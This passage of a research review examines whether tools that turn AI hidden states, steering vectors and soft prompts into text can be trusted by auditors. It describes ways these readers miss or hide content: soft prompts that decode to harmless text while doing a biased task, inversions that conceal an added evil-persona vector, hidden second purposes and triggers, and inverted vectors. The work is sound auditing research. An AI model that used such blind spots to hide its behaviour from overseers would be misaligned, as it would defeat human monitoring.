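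The proof shows what is possible rather than what training usually produces, and NLA training penalizes drift from the initial writing style. But Denamganaï reports an experiment in which Michael Zhang and Alex Turner started an NLA from deliberately implausible descriptions. Its reconstruction score (FVE) was 0.68, versus 0.70 for a standard NLA, although a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA.

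A high FVE doesn't require any insight into the model either. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the source text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, which is within the 0.6 to 0.8 range of published NLAs.

Denamganaï then measured how well a description helps someone choose between a true account and a false one. For each of about 95 real chatbot conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts and then up to eight rivals to each, which changed one or two claims. A judge saw the NLA's description of one hidden state and picked the account that fitted it best. The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats. Because some line-ups give the answer away by themselves, Denamganaï repeated the test with the description of a different conversation and used the result as a floor:

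gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, a gain of 12%. With Gemma-3-12B, the gain was 26%. When the judge read the conversation itself, the gain was almost 100%. Qwen's score was much higher, at 0.857, when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations. The descriptions were therefore good enough to identify the conversation but rarely showed whether a detail was correct. An Activation Oracle did no better, with a gain of 19% on Gemma, but Denamganaï asked it only to describe the text, which it wasn't trained to do.

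An auditor could answer all of these questions from the conversation, without an NLA. In another experiment, Denamganaï asked whether a hint had caused Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question. Sometimes the hint changed the answer, and sometimes it pointed to the option Qwen would have chosen anyway. The prompts look alike in both cases, so without the hidden state, an auditor can tell them apart only by running the question again without the hint. A simple probe could distinguish the two cases from the hidden state, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them gained at most 8%.

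Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test in which a small square marked the wrong option. Their NLAs stopped improving on this test after 100 training steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the states may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. The probe's success suggests that, at least for Denamganaï's hints, the states did contain this information and the reader's text omitted it.

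### Checks and their blind spots

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the input text alone | whether the reader does better than a model that sees only the text | knowledge that the reader supplied |
| Shuffled control: use a vector from another text | whether the output depends on the vector | whether the vector adds anything to the text |
| Re-embedding | whether an exemplar produces a similar state | wrong names and numbers |
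| Repeated sampling | whether the reader is consistent | a consistent bias |
| Paraphrase | whether reconstruction depends on exact wording | codes made of false statements |
| A different reconstructor | whether only the original pair can use the wording | errors that any reconstructor would overlook |
| Causal edit | whether changing a claim changes behaviour | whether the original claim was true |

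The text-only baseline and the shuffled control work best together. LIT's benchmark answers would probably pass a shuffled control, because they depend on which country the hidden states represent, but they don't beat the text-only baseline. A reader that does beat this baseline may have learned more than the baseline model, so PersonaQA also controls what each model has learned.

Re-embedding works only for exemplars, because a description of a state normally doesn't put the model in that state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy slightly, and this loss did not grow during training. Summarizing the descriptions reduced accuracy much more, but summarizing also removes information.

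Replacing the reconstructor is a stronger test because it can expose a code made of ordinary false statements. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* ran this test in the artificial setting where private codes had formed. In the coded positions, 53% to 89% of statements affected the original reconstructor's output, compared with 8% to 23% for an independently trained reconstructor. True statements kept their effect.

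Denamganaï tried the same swap on released NLAs. For Qwen's NLA, a reconstructor from Gemma's NLA distinguished true accounts from false ones about as well as the original reconstructor. For Gemma's NLA, the original reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than the replacement, but this advantage disappeared when the true account was reworded. Private codes therefore don't explain why both NLAs were so poor at this task.

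To test whether a description is right about what a state does, researchers have to change the state and watch the model, because none of these checks shows this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did so with their edit from "rabbit" to "mouse". It worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. They suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer, or that the reconstruction was imperfect. The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely.

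Their second edit avoids this problem. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its standing instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. In the NLA's description, even numbers were rewarded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised", averaged the resulting difference in the reconstructed vector over five descriptions, and added the average at a single token of the instructions. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when a random vector was added. The edit did not mention a preference for odd numbers, so Opus must have inferred it from the penalty on even numbers.

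Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but point out that the added vector may work like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised. In that case, the original state might be a belief, a copy of the instructions or just a tendency towards even numbers.

A random vector can't rule this out because it carries no message. A better control would make the same edit to a description of an unrelated state and add the resulting vector difference at the same token. If this control changed the answers just as much, the effect would come from the reconstructor's ability to turn words into effective vectors, and would be little evidence of whether the verbaliser had described the state correctly.

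## What does inversion return for a vector that no text produced?

Most tests so far used hidden states from real texts, so researchers could compare the output with the source text. A steering vector or an optimised training input has no source text, but an inverter still returns a text for it, which can look just like a successful reconstruction.

### Most vectors have no text

Let T be the set of all texts that a model accepts, and let Φ turn each text into a vector of d numbers. The vectors that texts can produce form the range of Φ:

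Φ(T) = { Φ(x) : x in T }

Because the set of texts T is finite, its embeddings Φ(T) are isolated points in a continuous space. Rounding makes the space finite too, but short texts still account for a tiny fraction of it. A 32-token text takes about 480 bits to specify, while an embedding of 768 16-bit numbers has 12,288 bits, so fewer than one in 2¹¹⁸⁰⁰ possible embeddings can come from such a text.

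The search for the closest text works the same way whether or not a text produced the vector. It always returns a result, because a finite set of texts always has a closest member, even if that member is a poor match.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, 2026) prove that steering moves hidden states outside the set that prompts can produce. Their theorem covers vectors made by subtracting one average from another, where each average is taken over at least two prompts. With probability one over the random starting weights, no other prompt produces exactly the steered state. These vectors needed their own proof because they are computed from the model's weights and so aren't independent random directions. Someone could still choose a vector that makes the steered state match another prompt's state, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the match would almost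 surely fail at the next token.

The theorem doesn't cover near matches, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work, but their experiments suggest that the gap between steered and ordinary states is large. They ran SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt token by token, on three small chat models. It recovered the prompts from ordinary states but failed at the first token every time on steered states, because no token in the vocabulary gave a close match.

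A version of SipIt modified to accept the nearest token at each position returned the original prompt in most cases. In one example, a small Llama model was asked how to get ahead in a career quickly, with a vector for an evil persona added. The steered model recommended sabotage, while the unsteered model gave ordinary advice about goals and networking. SipIt reconstructed the career question word for word, so an auditor who read only the reconstruction would see no sign of the added vector.

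### An example in two dimensions

Suppose vectors have only two numbers and only three texts exist, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.8, 0.6). The table shows what inversion returns for four vectors made by arithmetic.

| Target | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Cosine with C | Text returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of A and B: (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.99 | C |
| A − B: (1, −1) | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.14 | A |
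| B − A: (−1, 1) | −0.71 | 0.71 | −0.14 | B |
| −A − B: (−1, −1) | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.99 | A or B |

Inverting the average of A and B returns C, which is neither source. Inverting the difference A − B returns A, so the output omits "away from B". Every direction within an arc of about 153 degrees returns A. For the last target, even the best text has an embedding that points mostly in the opposite direction.

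A real model has far more than three texts, so a mixture may lie near a text that mentions both sources. The documentation of the *vec2text* software gives an example that mixes the embeddings of two texts, a sentence about a PhD student named Jack Morris and the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. For an equal mixture, a single guess mentioned physics and astronomy, which are in neither text. A wider search joined the sentence about Morris to a garbled piece of the Dickens text. When the Dickens text made up only 20% of the mixture, the same search returned only the sentence about Morris, word for word.

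In *Vec2Sent*, Kerscher and Eger (2020) also tried subtraction. They took the vector for "he is a doctor", subtracted the vector for "his name is robert" and added the vector for "her name is julia". With two of the embedding models they tested, the decoder produced "she is a doctor". With a third, it produced "she is a nurse", which Kerscher and Eger attribute to gender bias in the embedding model. With plain averages of word vectors, it produced only "a.i."

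A steering vector is probably harder to decode than a vector produced by Kerscher and Eger's formula. Their formula adds two sentence vectors and subtracts one, so one copy of any component that all sentence vectors share remains. A steering vector is one average minus another, so the shared component cancels.

A sparse autoencoder can use only positive amounts of the features in its dictionary. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) gave one a steering vector for corrigibility. Four of the five features that activated most strongly were also in the top five for a vector of zeros, so they reflected the autoencoder's built-in offsets rather than the steering vector.

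The autoencoder also could not represent a push away from a feature. Of the features active on the prompts used to build the vector, 51.2% were stronger on the prompts that did not show corrigibility. The vector should push away from these features, but the autoencoder scored them as zero. It can also replace a push away from one feature with a false push towards another that points nearly the opposite way. In one case, it did this with a feature that was rarely active on either set of prompts.

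### Soft prompts

The best-tested real case is the soft prompt, a short sequence of input vectors that an optimiser tunes for one task while the model's weights stay fixed. The optimiser looks for

p* = the sequence p that minimises the average loss of M(p + x) against y

where M is the model, x is an input text, y is the correct answer and p + x means that the tuned vectors come before the text. Nothing in this formula keeps the vectors close to those of real words.

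The simplest way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the nearest token. According to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025), the result is gibberish, and using those tokens as a prompt loses all of the soft prompt's improvement. An auditor who sees gibberish can at least tell that the method has failed.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest tokens can also form a readable text about something else. They chose an arbitrary text t with L tokens and input vectors E(t), and tuned the soft prompt to minimise

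task loss + γ ‖p − E(t)‖² / L

where γ sets how strongly the vectors must stay near the chosen text. They did this for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large with 62 texts, which were instructions for other tasks or random sentences. On four of the tasks, the decoded tokens had an average overlap of at least 94% with the chosen text, while accuracy fell by about 2% or less in relative terms. On the fifth, overlap was 86% and the loss of accuracy 2.3%. One soft prompt for sorting news by topic decoded exactly to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, yet it sorted 89.2% of articles correctly.

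The mismatch arises because, as with the arc around A, every vector in a region has the same nearest token, but later layers can respond to those vectors very differently. The mismatch was easier to produce in larger models. The relative loss of accuracy on a sentiment task was 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% with the largest. Khashabi and colleagues also forced soft prompts to decode to correct descriptions of their tasks, but these prompts were no more accurate than those that decoded to unrelated text.

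Khashabi and colleagues built the mismatches on purpose, so their results show what a dishonest developer could do, but not how often ordinary training produces a readable but misleading text. In their example, a soft prompt for ranking job applicants discriminates against a minority but decodes to a harmless description. An auditor could test for this by using the decoded text as a prompt and checking whether the model ranks the same applicants as it does with the soft prompt.

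Nearest-token decoding treats each vector separately and skips the model's processing. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduced InSPEcT, which uses that processing. InSPEcT applies Patchscopes to the soft prompt's hidden states, with a target prompt that lists several other classification tasks and their labels. The model should then continue the list with a description of the soft prompt's task.

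The best descriptions named every label and reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.8 to 0.9 against reference descriptions. Descriptions generally improved as the soft prompt became more accurate during training, which suggests the model wasn't just guessing common tasks. Ramati and colleagues left one of their five datasets out of the results because both the soft prompts and the descriptions were poor.

InSPEcT also revealed signs of bias that a description of the task would not contain. Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on a dataset in which certain words are misleading clues to the answer. They then used InSPEcT to ask which features the soft prompt used. When a misleading word appeared in the output, the model's predictions tended to lean towards the answer associated with that word, but they showed no bias on average when none appeared.

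The descriptions can also leave out answers that the vectors can produce. For film reviews with five possible ratings, they often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral". Yet with soft prompts whose descriptions named only three ratings, the model still rated 43.1% of the "terrible" reviews as terrible. This counts against Ramati and colleagues' suggestion that the soft prompts may not have learned the other ratings.

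Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill later found much larger failures. For *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026), they generated 5,500 small classification tasks and trained a soft prompt for each. On the test tasks, InSPEcT named none of the labels. For a soft prompt that sorts sentences by musical instrument, it described the task of distinguishing Shakespeare from Marlowe. That task is one of the examples Ramati and colleagues wrote for the target prompt, so the description probably came from that prompt and not from the vectors.

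This comparison may understate how well InSPEcT works, because its results depend heavily on the choice of layers. Finding the best layers takes about 25 minutes per task, so Kongsomjit and colleagues used the same layers for the whole collection. InSPEcT still named every label in their tests on three of the original five datasets.

Kongsomjit and colleagues' alternative is a translator, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on pairs of soft prompts and label lists. It named 80% of the labels on the test tasks. They trained a second translator on 539 more varied tasks with written instructions, then used its outputs as ordinary prompts for new tasks. These prompts scored an average ROUGE-L of 0.22, compared with 0.70 for the soft prompts. For each task, they chose the best of ten outputs by testing them on training examples, which an auditor may not have.

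The 32% understates how well the translator identifies tasks. The original written instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so even a correct description misses most of what a soft prompt does. Kongsomjit and colleagues point out that their translator learned to describe the task but not how the soft prompt solves it. Its descriptions can also be fluent but completely wrong, as when it described a soft prompt for the five film ratings as sorting messages into invitations, requests to retweet and information.

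### Directions that a reader cannot express

The MAEM, which writes texts meant to reproduce a given vector, fails on some directions even though texts that activate them exist. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested it on 512 features from a sparse autoencoder. It failed to activate 11.3% of them with eight samples per feature and 6.5% with 64, so bad luck in sampling explains only part of the problem. In a larger test, the features it missed were active a median of 2,760 times in a corpus of 60.8 million tokens.

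Most failures were among rare features, especially those that depend on a text's structure. The MAEM missed 37.7% of features for templates, 34.4% for copies of earlier text and 25.2% for lists and tables, but only 4.5% for particular words and 1.6% for topics.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that a single direction can leave the context unspecified. For example, a direction for the end of a table row might not specify the columns that must come before it. As evidence, they gave another language model 16 passages that activate each feature, but not the direction itself, and it failed on only 4.8% of features with eight attempts. Training the MAEM on passages for the features it had missed didn't help, and in one test it fixed 26 features but broke 304 others.

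The evidence fits the conjecture but doesn't settle it. The 16 passages show the other model what a suitable text looks like, whereas the MAEM has to infer this from the direction, which a better-trained reader might be able to do. A useful test would be whether NLAs and Activation Oracles also do worse on these features, as the conjecture predicts.

When the MAEM fails, it usually produces "coherent text about something adjacent", so its output doesn't look like a failure. Running the text through the studied model reveals the failure, but this check relies on the known threshold at which each feature counts as active, and a steering vector has no such threshold.

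### Does reporting the remaining distance help?

An inverter could also output the distance between the target vector and the vector of the text it returns. This would have flagged the steered career question. The inverter recovered the right prompt, but that prompt's states were far from the steered ones, whereas without steering they would match the target almost perfectly. An auditor could infer from the distance that something had been added, but not that it was an evil persona.

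A small distance does not guarantee that the returned text describes the vector correctly. In the two-dimensional example, C has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the average of A and B but is still the wrong answer. Khashabi and colleagues trained their soft prompts to stay close to the vectors of an unrelated text, and the prompts still did their original tasks.

A large distance doesn't prove that the text is wrong either. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small add-ons for a model. When a trigger word appears, each add-on adds a vector to the residual stream, which makes the model produce a hidden set of words. Given the added vector, the MAEM named at least one of the hidden words in 85% of its samples. This is an upper limit, because the researchers knew the answer when they chose the sign of each vector. The MAEM's best texts had an average cosine of only 0.066 with the vectors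 the researchers compared, about the same as the best corpus passages had with random vectors. Searching the corpus for the added vectors gave a higher cosine, 0.088, but only 2% of those passages named a hidden word. An auditor who kept the texts with the higher cosine would have kept the corpus passages and discarded the MAEM's more accurate texts.

The direction of the remaining vector can be more useful than its length. Removing the part of A − B that lies along A leaves (0, −1). Inverting this returns A again, with a cosine of 0, but inverting its negative returns B exactly. An auditor should therefore invert both the original vector and its negative, and do the same with the remainder.

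This can also produce a convincing but false account. Removing the average's component along C leaves (−0.06, 0.08), for which the nearest text is B. The auditor would conclude that the vector was mostly C with a little B, when it was half A and half B. Different combinations of texts can also produce the same vector. Because 0.8 of A plus 0.6 of B equals C exactly, the auditor could not use any distance to tell whether that vector came from the text C or from combining A and B.

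## Can inversion identify what a steering vector encodes?

A steering vector has no source text, but researchers who build one know what they built it from, so they can check whether a reader names the right content. The content is clearest when an optimiser has made the vector for a single sentence. *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?* (2019) searches for the vector z that makes a trained language model most likely to produce a chosen sentence x₁, …, x_T:

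z* = the vector z that maximises Σ log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}, z)

The method then fixes z and searches for the most probable sentence, which should be the original. Subramani and colleagues applied the idea to steering vectors in 2022, optimising a vector until a frozen model reproduced a chosen sentence.

An auditor doesn't need a separate decoder here, because the model writes out the encoded sentence when it runs with the vector. Even so, the 2019 search found many different vectors that recovered the same sentence about equally well. Most steering vectors are harder to interpret because they encode a topic or trait that could appear in many sentences.

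### Choosing from ten concepts

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested several readers on 453 steering vectors for Qwen3.6-27B. Of these, 334 encode features of text, such as plant viruses or calls to action. Each is the difference between an average over 48 texts with the feature and an average over 48 without it. The other 119 encode persona behaviours, such as narcissism or resisting shutdown. An optimiser trained each of these on pairs of statements, one the persona would make and one it wouldn't.

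Each reader received only the vector. A language model judge then used eight of the reader's texts to pick the concept from a list of ten, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. For the behaviours, the list contained five behaviours and their opposites, and choosing the opposite counted as an error. The J-lens outputs single tokens, so the judge used a short summary of its top ten tokens instead.

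| Source of the texts | Text features | Persona behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| J-lens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Corpus search | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| The model itself, steered with the vector | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Other texts known to show the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Untrained copy of the model, given the vector | 19.5% | 13.2% |
| MAEM texts for a different vector | 0.0% | 4.0% |

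The differences between the MAEM and the NLA could be due to chance. Both clearly outperformed the J-lens and corpus search, even though the MAEM was not trained on steering vectors. The last row shows that the MAEM's texts depend on the vector it receives. A single MAEM text was enough to identify 93.7% of the text features.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues added the vector at every position and had the model generate text from an empty prompt. This output did about as well as either reader on persona behaviours, but the MAEM did better on text features, by ten percentage points.

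The direct test depends on finding a suitable strength. At a quarter of the strength used in the table, only 31.4% of the text features and 23.9% of the behaviours could be identified from the steered model's texts. At twice the table's strength, accuracy was slightly higher than in the table for text features but fell to 79.1% for behaviours, and about 41% of the behaviour samples were looping or otherwise malformed. De Schamphelaere and colleagues chose the strength after seeing the scores, so the table shows steering near its best. An auditor with an unknown vector would have to try several strengths, whereas the readers rescale every vector to a standard length.

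The scores are also much lower outside ordinary prose. On the same benchmark, the MAEM scored 69.5% on the 128 concepts about code and 42.1% on the 38 about mathematics. Over all 500 concepts, it scored 85.0% and the NLA scored 83.0%. Part of the difficulty is in the test itself, since the judge identified the right mathematical concept only half the time even when given texts known to show it.

For persona behaviours, more samples would not necessarily fix the errors. The judge saw eight separate sets of eight MAEM texts for each vector, and it was right about all eight sets for 93 of the 119 vectors. Its overall score was 83.7%, so it averaged only about 25% on the other 26. Repeating the test on one of those vectors would mostly produce more wrong answers.

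### What the list leaves out

The judge chose from a list of ten concepts that included the right answer, but a real audit would have no such list. Given the list, the judge identified the vector encoding Machiavellianism from all eight sets of texts. One MAEM text for this vector described printer cartridges as tools for getting in at any cost, whatever the law, and a reader without the list might conclude that the vector was about printers.

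NLA descriptions have a similar problem. For a vector that encodes a desire to remove safety precautions in order to be more helpful, the NLA produced a description of a Wikipedia-style article on numerology and optimisation theory, with arguments about maximising human happiness and freedom. The judge again got all eight sets right, presumably because the description mentioned happiness and freedom. Activation Oracles were also more accurate in the secret-word test when given a list of candidates.

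The judge can also miss a concept that is clear in the texts. For a vector encoding structured lists, all 64 MAEM samples were lists, but the items were about politics. The judge chose a concept that matched their content rather than their format. A person who looked at the layout might have done better.

Nor does the test show whether a reader would notice a hidden second purpose. Suppose a vector is v = a + 0.3b, where a and b are perpendicular directions of length 1, a is the advertised purpose and b is a hidden one. A text that expresses only a would have a cosine similarity to v of

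1 / √(1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.96

The MAEM's best texts reached only 0.85 to 0.87 on ordinary hidden states, so an auditor couldn't tell whether a gap came from a missing purpose or from the usual error. The judge would mark the answer correct, because the list has only one right answer. Subtracting the known part and inverting the remainder might reveal b, but De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not test this.

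Their experiments with trained add-ons do show how well the MAEM can find a hidden trigger. Each add-on adds one vector to the residual stream and uses another to determine when it activates. Given the second vector, the MAEM named the trigger in 69% of samples when it was a word such as "Norway" or "violin", but never when it was a three-digit code. The 69% comes from using whichever of the vector and its negative gave the better result. An auditor who didn't know which to use and sampled from both would see the trigger in 35% of the combined samples.

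Naming a vector's intended concept also doesn't reveal its side effects. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, cite a "happiness" vector that made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, and a vector for awareness of gender bias that increased age bias. A reader that answered "happiness" would pass a ten-way test, but the auditor would learn nothing about the harmful requests.

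Sometimes an auditor can read a running model's hidden states but doesn't have the vector that someone is adding to them. Bazzani and Mossing simulated this by adding vectors for 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. Their NLA, trained on layer 24, mentioned the added concept more reliably when it read the state at layer 12 or 18. The brief training that made descriptions more accurate about the text also made the NLA less sensitive to added concepts, possibly because it penalised false claims about the text, and an added concept is not in the text.

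### Different vectors with similar effects

A reader might name the right concept and still describe a part of the vector that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) that infinitely many vectors steer a model in the same way, so behaviour alone can't show which direction represents a concept.

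Their proof uses a linear approximation. Let o(h) be the scores that a model gives all possible next tokens when the hidden state is h. The Jacobian J is a matrix that records how each score responds to a small change in h. For a steering vector v at low strength α,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

The null space of J is the set of vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding any of them to v leaves the approximate effect unchanged:

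J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and only the first affects the later layers. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 3) then steer identically. But (1, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with (0, 1), so an inverter would return a text about whatever the second number represents. The text would match the vector well but would not explain how the vector steers the model.

The size of a real model's null space is less clear. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each dimension of the hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns, so J may have no exact null space. The proof also treats the null space as the same for every prompt, but J changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

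Venkatesh and Kurapath support the assumption of a large null space by measuring how many directions hidden states vary in. They found about 60 in Llama, using 200 prompts. But if they took one state per prompt, as their definitions suggest, the states could span at most 200 directions, so at least 95% of the space would have looked unused regardless of how the model used it. They also acknowledge that they did not check whether the later layers ignore the unused directions.

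Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the claim more directly. They built vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. They added a random direction perpendicular to each vector and used classifiers to score the trait in the model's answers. They measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. It averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their cutoff of 0.2 for a negligible effect. The added direction had length 1 while v kept its natural length, so the disturbance may have been small in comparison.

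Other tests were less clear. Across 50 random directions, the average change reached 0.29 for sentiment in Qwen. In a comparison of prompt types, the average change was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the type used to build the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers.

They also compared the next-token scores directly, this time with an added direction of the same length as v. In Llama, adding this direction changed the scores 54% to 84% as much as steering with v did, and in Qwen, 85% to 105% as much. The outputs were therefore far from identical, even where the trait scores were similar.

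Venkatesh and Kurapath nonetheless count this test as support, because adding a perpendicular vector to v changed the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But a model equally sensitive to all directions would give a ratio of about 0.71, because replacing v with a perpendicular vector of equal length moves the hidden state √2 times as far as adding one does. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, which is some evidence that it responds less to the added directions.

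In another experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted two vectors for each trait, one by averaging differences and one by finding the direction in which the hidden states varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the trait scores differed by a d of only 0.19. This could mean that very different vectors can have the same effect, or that neither vector had much effect. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't include the unsteered model.

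The experiments show that a trait score can't identify a vector, but they don't rule out that the rest of the vector affects what the model says. Two vectors that make a model equally formal may still differ in their other effects, so an auditor has reason to test for more than the advertised trait.

### Vectors that push the wrong way

Labelling a vector by its training texts also relies on the vector representing them well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that when the differences between paired examples point in different directions, their average represents the behaviour poorly and steers unreliably. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) studies how to predict this from how well the vector separates examples that show the behaviour from those that don't. In an artificial setting where the true direction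 was known, vectors that separated the examples better also tended to be more accurate.

But a vector that separates examples of a concept well doesn't necessarily steer the model toward that concept. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors that detect a concept reliably but suppress it when added. They built each vector as a difference between average outputs of a single attention head. With one such vector in Qwen 2.5 14B, wealth-seeking answers scored higher than other answers 97% of the time. Adding more of this vector made the model choose wealth-seeking answers less often on a multiple-choice test, and subtracting it made the model choose them more often.

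Torop and colleagues found inverted vectors for all five concepts they tried in all three models. They steered many heads one at a time and kept the three clearest cases for each combination of concept and model, so this search doesn't measure how common such vectors are. A second experiment suggests they are common enough to weaken an existing method, Inference-Time Intervention, which steers many heads at once and picks those whose vectors separate the examples best. When they reversed the vectors they believed to be inverted, results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

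They identify inverted vectors without generating any text. They steer one head at strength α and measure how the output of a later head moves along that head's own vector for the concept, μ:

κ(α) = average of [a(q; α) − a(q)] · μ / standard deviation of a(q) · μ

Here a(q) is the later head's ordinary output at the end of a question q, and a(q; α) is its output under steering. If κ rises with α, the later head responds as if the concept were more present. A falling κ means the opposite, and the vector is then probably inverted. The sign of this trend, averaged over many later heads, classified 82% of 90 vectors correctly.

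This matters for inversion because the MAEM's training rewards texts whose hidden states point along the vector, which is a form of detection. Given an inverted vector for wealth-seeking, a perfect MAEM would write about the pursuit of money, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the vector makes the model greedier. The re-embedding check would support this conclusion, because the texts do match the vector. The auditor could find the error only by adding the vector to the model or using a test like κ.

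Torop and colleagues studied single heads, so how often this happens to vectors added to the residual stream is unknown. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' results suggest that it was uncommon among their persona vectors. The judge identified the right behaviour from the steered model's texts 86.8% of the time, even when its opposite was on the list. Inversion could account for some of the remaining 13%, as could malformed text and mistakes by the judge.

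### Splitting a vector into parts

If a vector mixes several influences, a list of its parts would be more useful than a single label. Sparse autoencoders are designed to produce such lists for hidden states, but their lists for steering vectors can mostly reflect built-in offsets, as Mayne and colleagues found with the corrigibility vector. The formula for the feature scores shows why:

f(v) = σ(Wv + b)

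W compares the vector with each feature, b is a fixed offset for each feature, and σ sets negative scores to zero. A steering vector is much shorter than a hidden state, so Wv is small and b dominates. The highest-scoring feature got 95.0 for the corrigibility vector and 89.1 for a vector of zeros.

Making the vector longer doesn't solve this, because the offsets are meant to cancel a component that ordinary hidden states share and a steering vector lacks. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the hidden states from both prompts in each pair, then subtracting one set of feature activations from the other. This would also preserve pushes away from a feature, which the autoencoder otherwise loses, but they left testing it to later work.

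Hiramatsu and colleagues instead train a small autoencoder on the differences themselves, and name its directions by what they do to the model:

1. They collect hidden states from two sets of texts, such as answers to medical questions and answers to general instructions.
2. They match each state from the first set to the most similar state from the second and subtract. Matching similar states removes much of what depends on the particular word.
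3. They train an autoencoder with only 16 directions to rebuild these differences.
4. They steer the model with each direction, and a language model compares the steered and unsteered answers and writes a label.
5. They steer the model on 128 new instructions to check the label, and discard directions whose labels are inaccurate, irrelevant or redundant.

In one layer of a Qwen model, the medical vector split into parts labelled cell signalling, treatments and procedures, research findings, and diseases and complications. These labels come from the model's answers, so unlike labels from inversion, they can't describe a part of the vector that has no effect or get a part's direction backwards.

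The parts also usually had more consistent effects than the undivided vector. For each of 128 instructions, a judge named the main concept that steering had introduced, and Hiramatsu and colleagues measured how similar the names were. The parts scored higher on average than the undivided vector in seven of eight combinations of model, layer and dataset. In the exception, a vector built from a wide range of unsafe answers mostly made the model talk about cyberattacks, so labeling it "unsafe" after its training data would have described its effect poorly.

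Other vectors built from the same unsafe answers contained parts that pushed the model towards calling a request illegal. Removing such parts changed the steered model's behaviour, mainly at the earlier of the two layers tested, so they were not just artefacts of the labelling.

The lists are incomplete, however, because only two to seven of the 16 directions passed the checks each time, and the rest went unnamed. Some of the gain in consistency came from the checks, because randomly chosen differences also became more consistent when filtered by the same checks. Language models did all the labelling and scoring, with no human labels for comparison.

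The lists also depend on the method used. When Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a set of vectors, the parts were about as consistent but had different meanings. In one layer of Qwen, the autoencoder split the unsafe vector into parts about manipulation, propaganda and hacking, among others, while singular value decomposition produced parts about empathy, consequences, safety precautions and the law. An auditor could therefore find a hidden purpose with one method and miss it with the other.

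The procedure also requires the texts used to compute the vector, and Hiramatsu and colleagues used thousands from each set. An auditor who has only the finished vector can still steer the model on many different instructions and list what changes. For the undivided medical vector, this revealed immune signalling, mouse models and scientific studies, but also the fuel consumption of heavy traffic. The auditor could use texts from inversion to choose some of the instructions.

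## Can inversion show what latent training examples teach?

A steering vector affects a model only while someone is adding it, whereas training on a latent example changes the weights, so its effect remains after the example is gone. An auditor who obtains such examples wants to know what they contain and, more importantly, what a model learns from them.

### Preference pairs made by adding noise

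LENS, the method of Tao and colleagues, starts from ordinary preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred answer and a rejected one. It runs each prompt and answer through a language model and keeps the last layer's final hidden state. A variational autoencoder, a pair of small networks, then learns to compress each state into a short code z and expand it again. To create a new example, LENS adds random noise η to the code before expanding it:

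ê = g(z + η)

where g is the expanding network. The new vector ê keeps the label of the answer it came from. The reward model r is another small network, which gives each vector a score. For a preferred vector ê₊ and a rejected one ê₋, training minimises

−log σ(r(ê₊) − r(ê₋))

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred vector has a clearly higher score.

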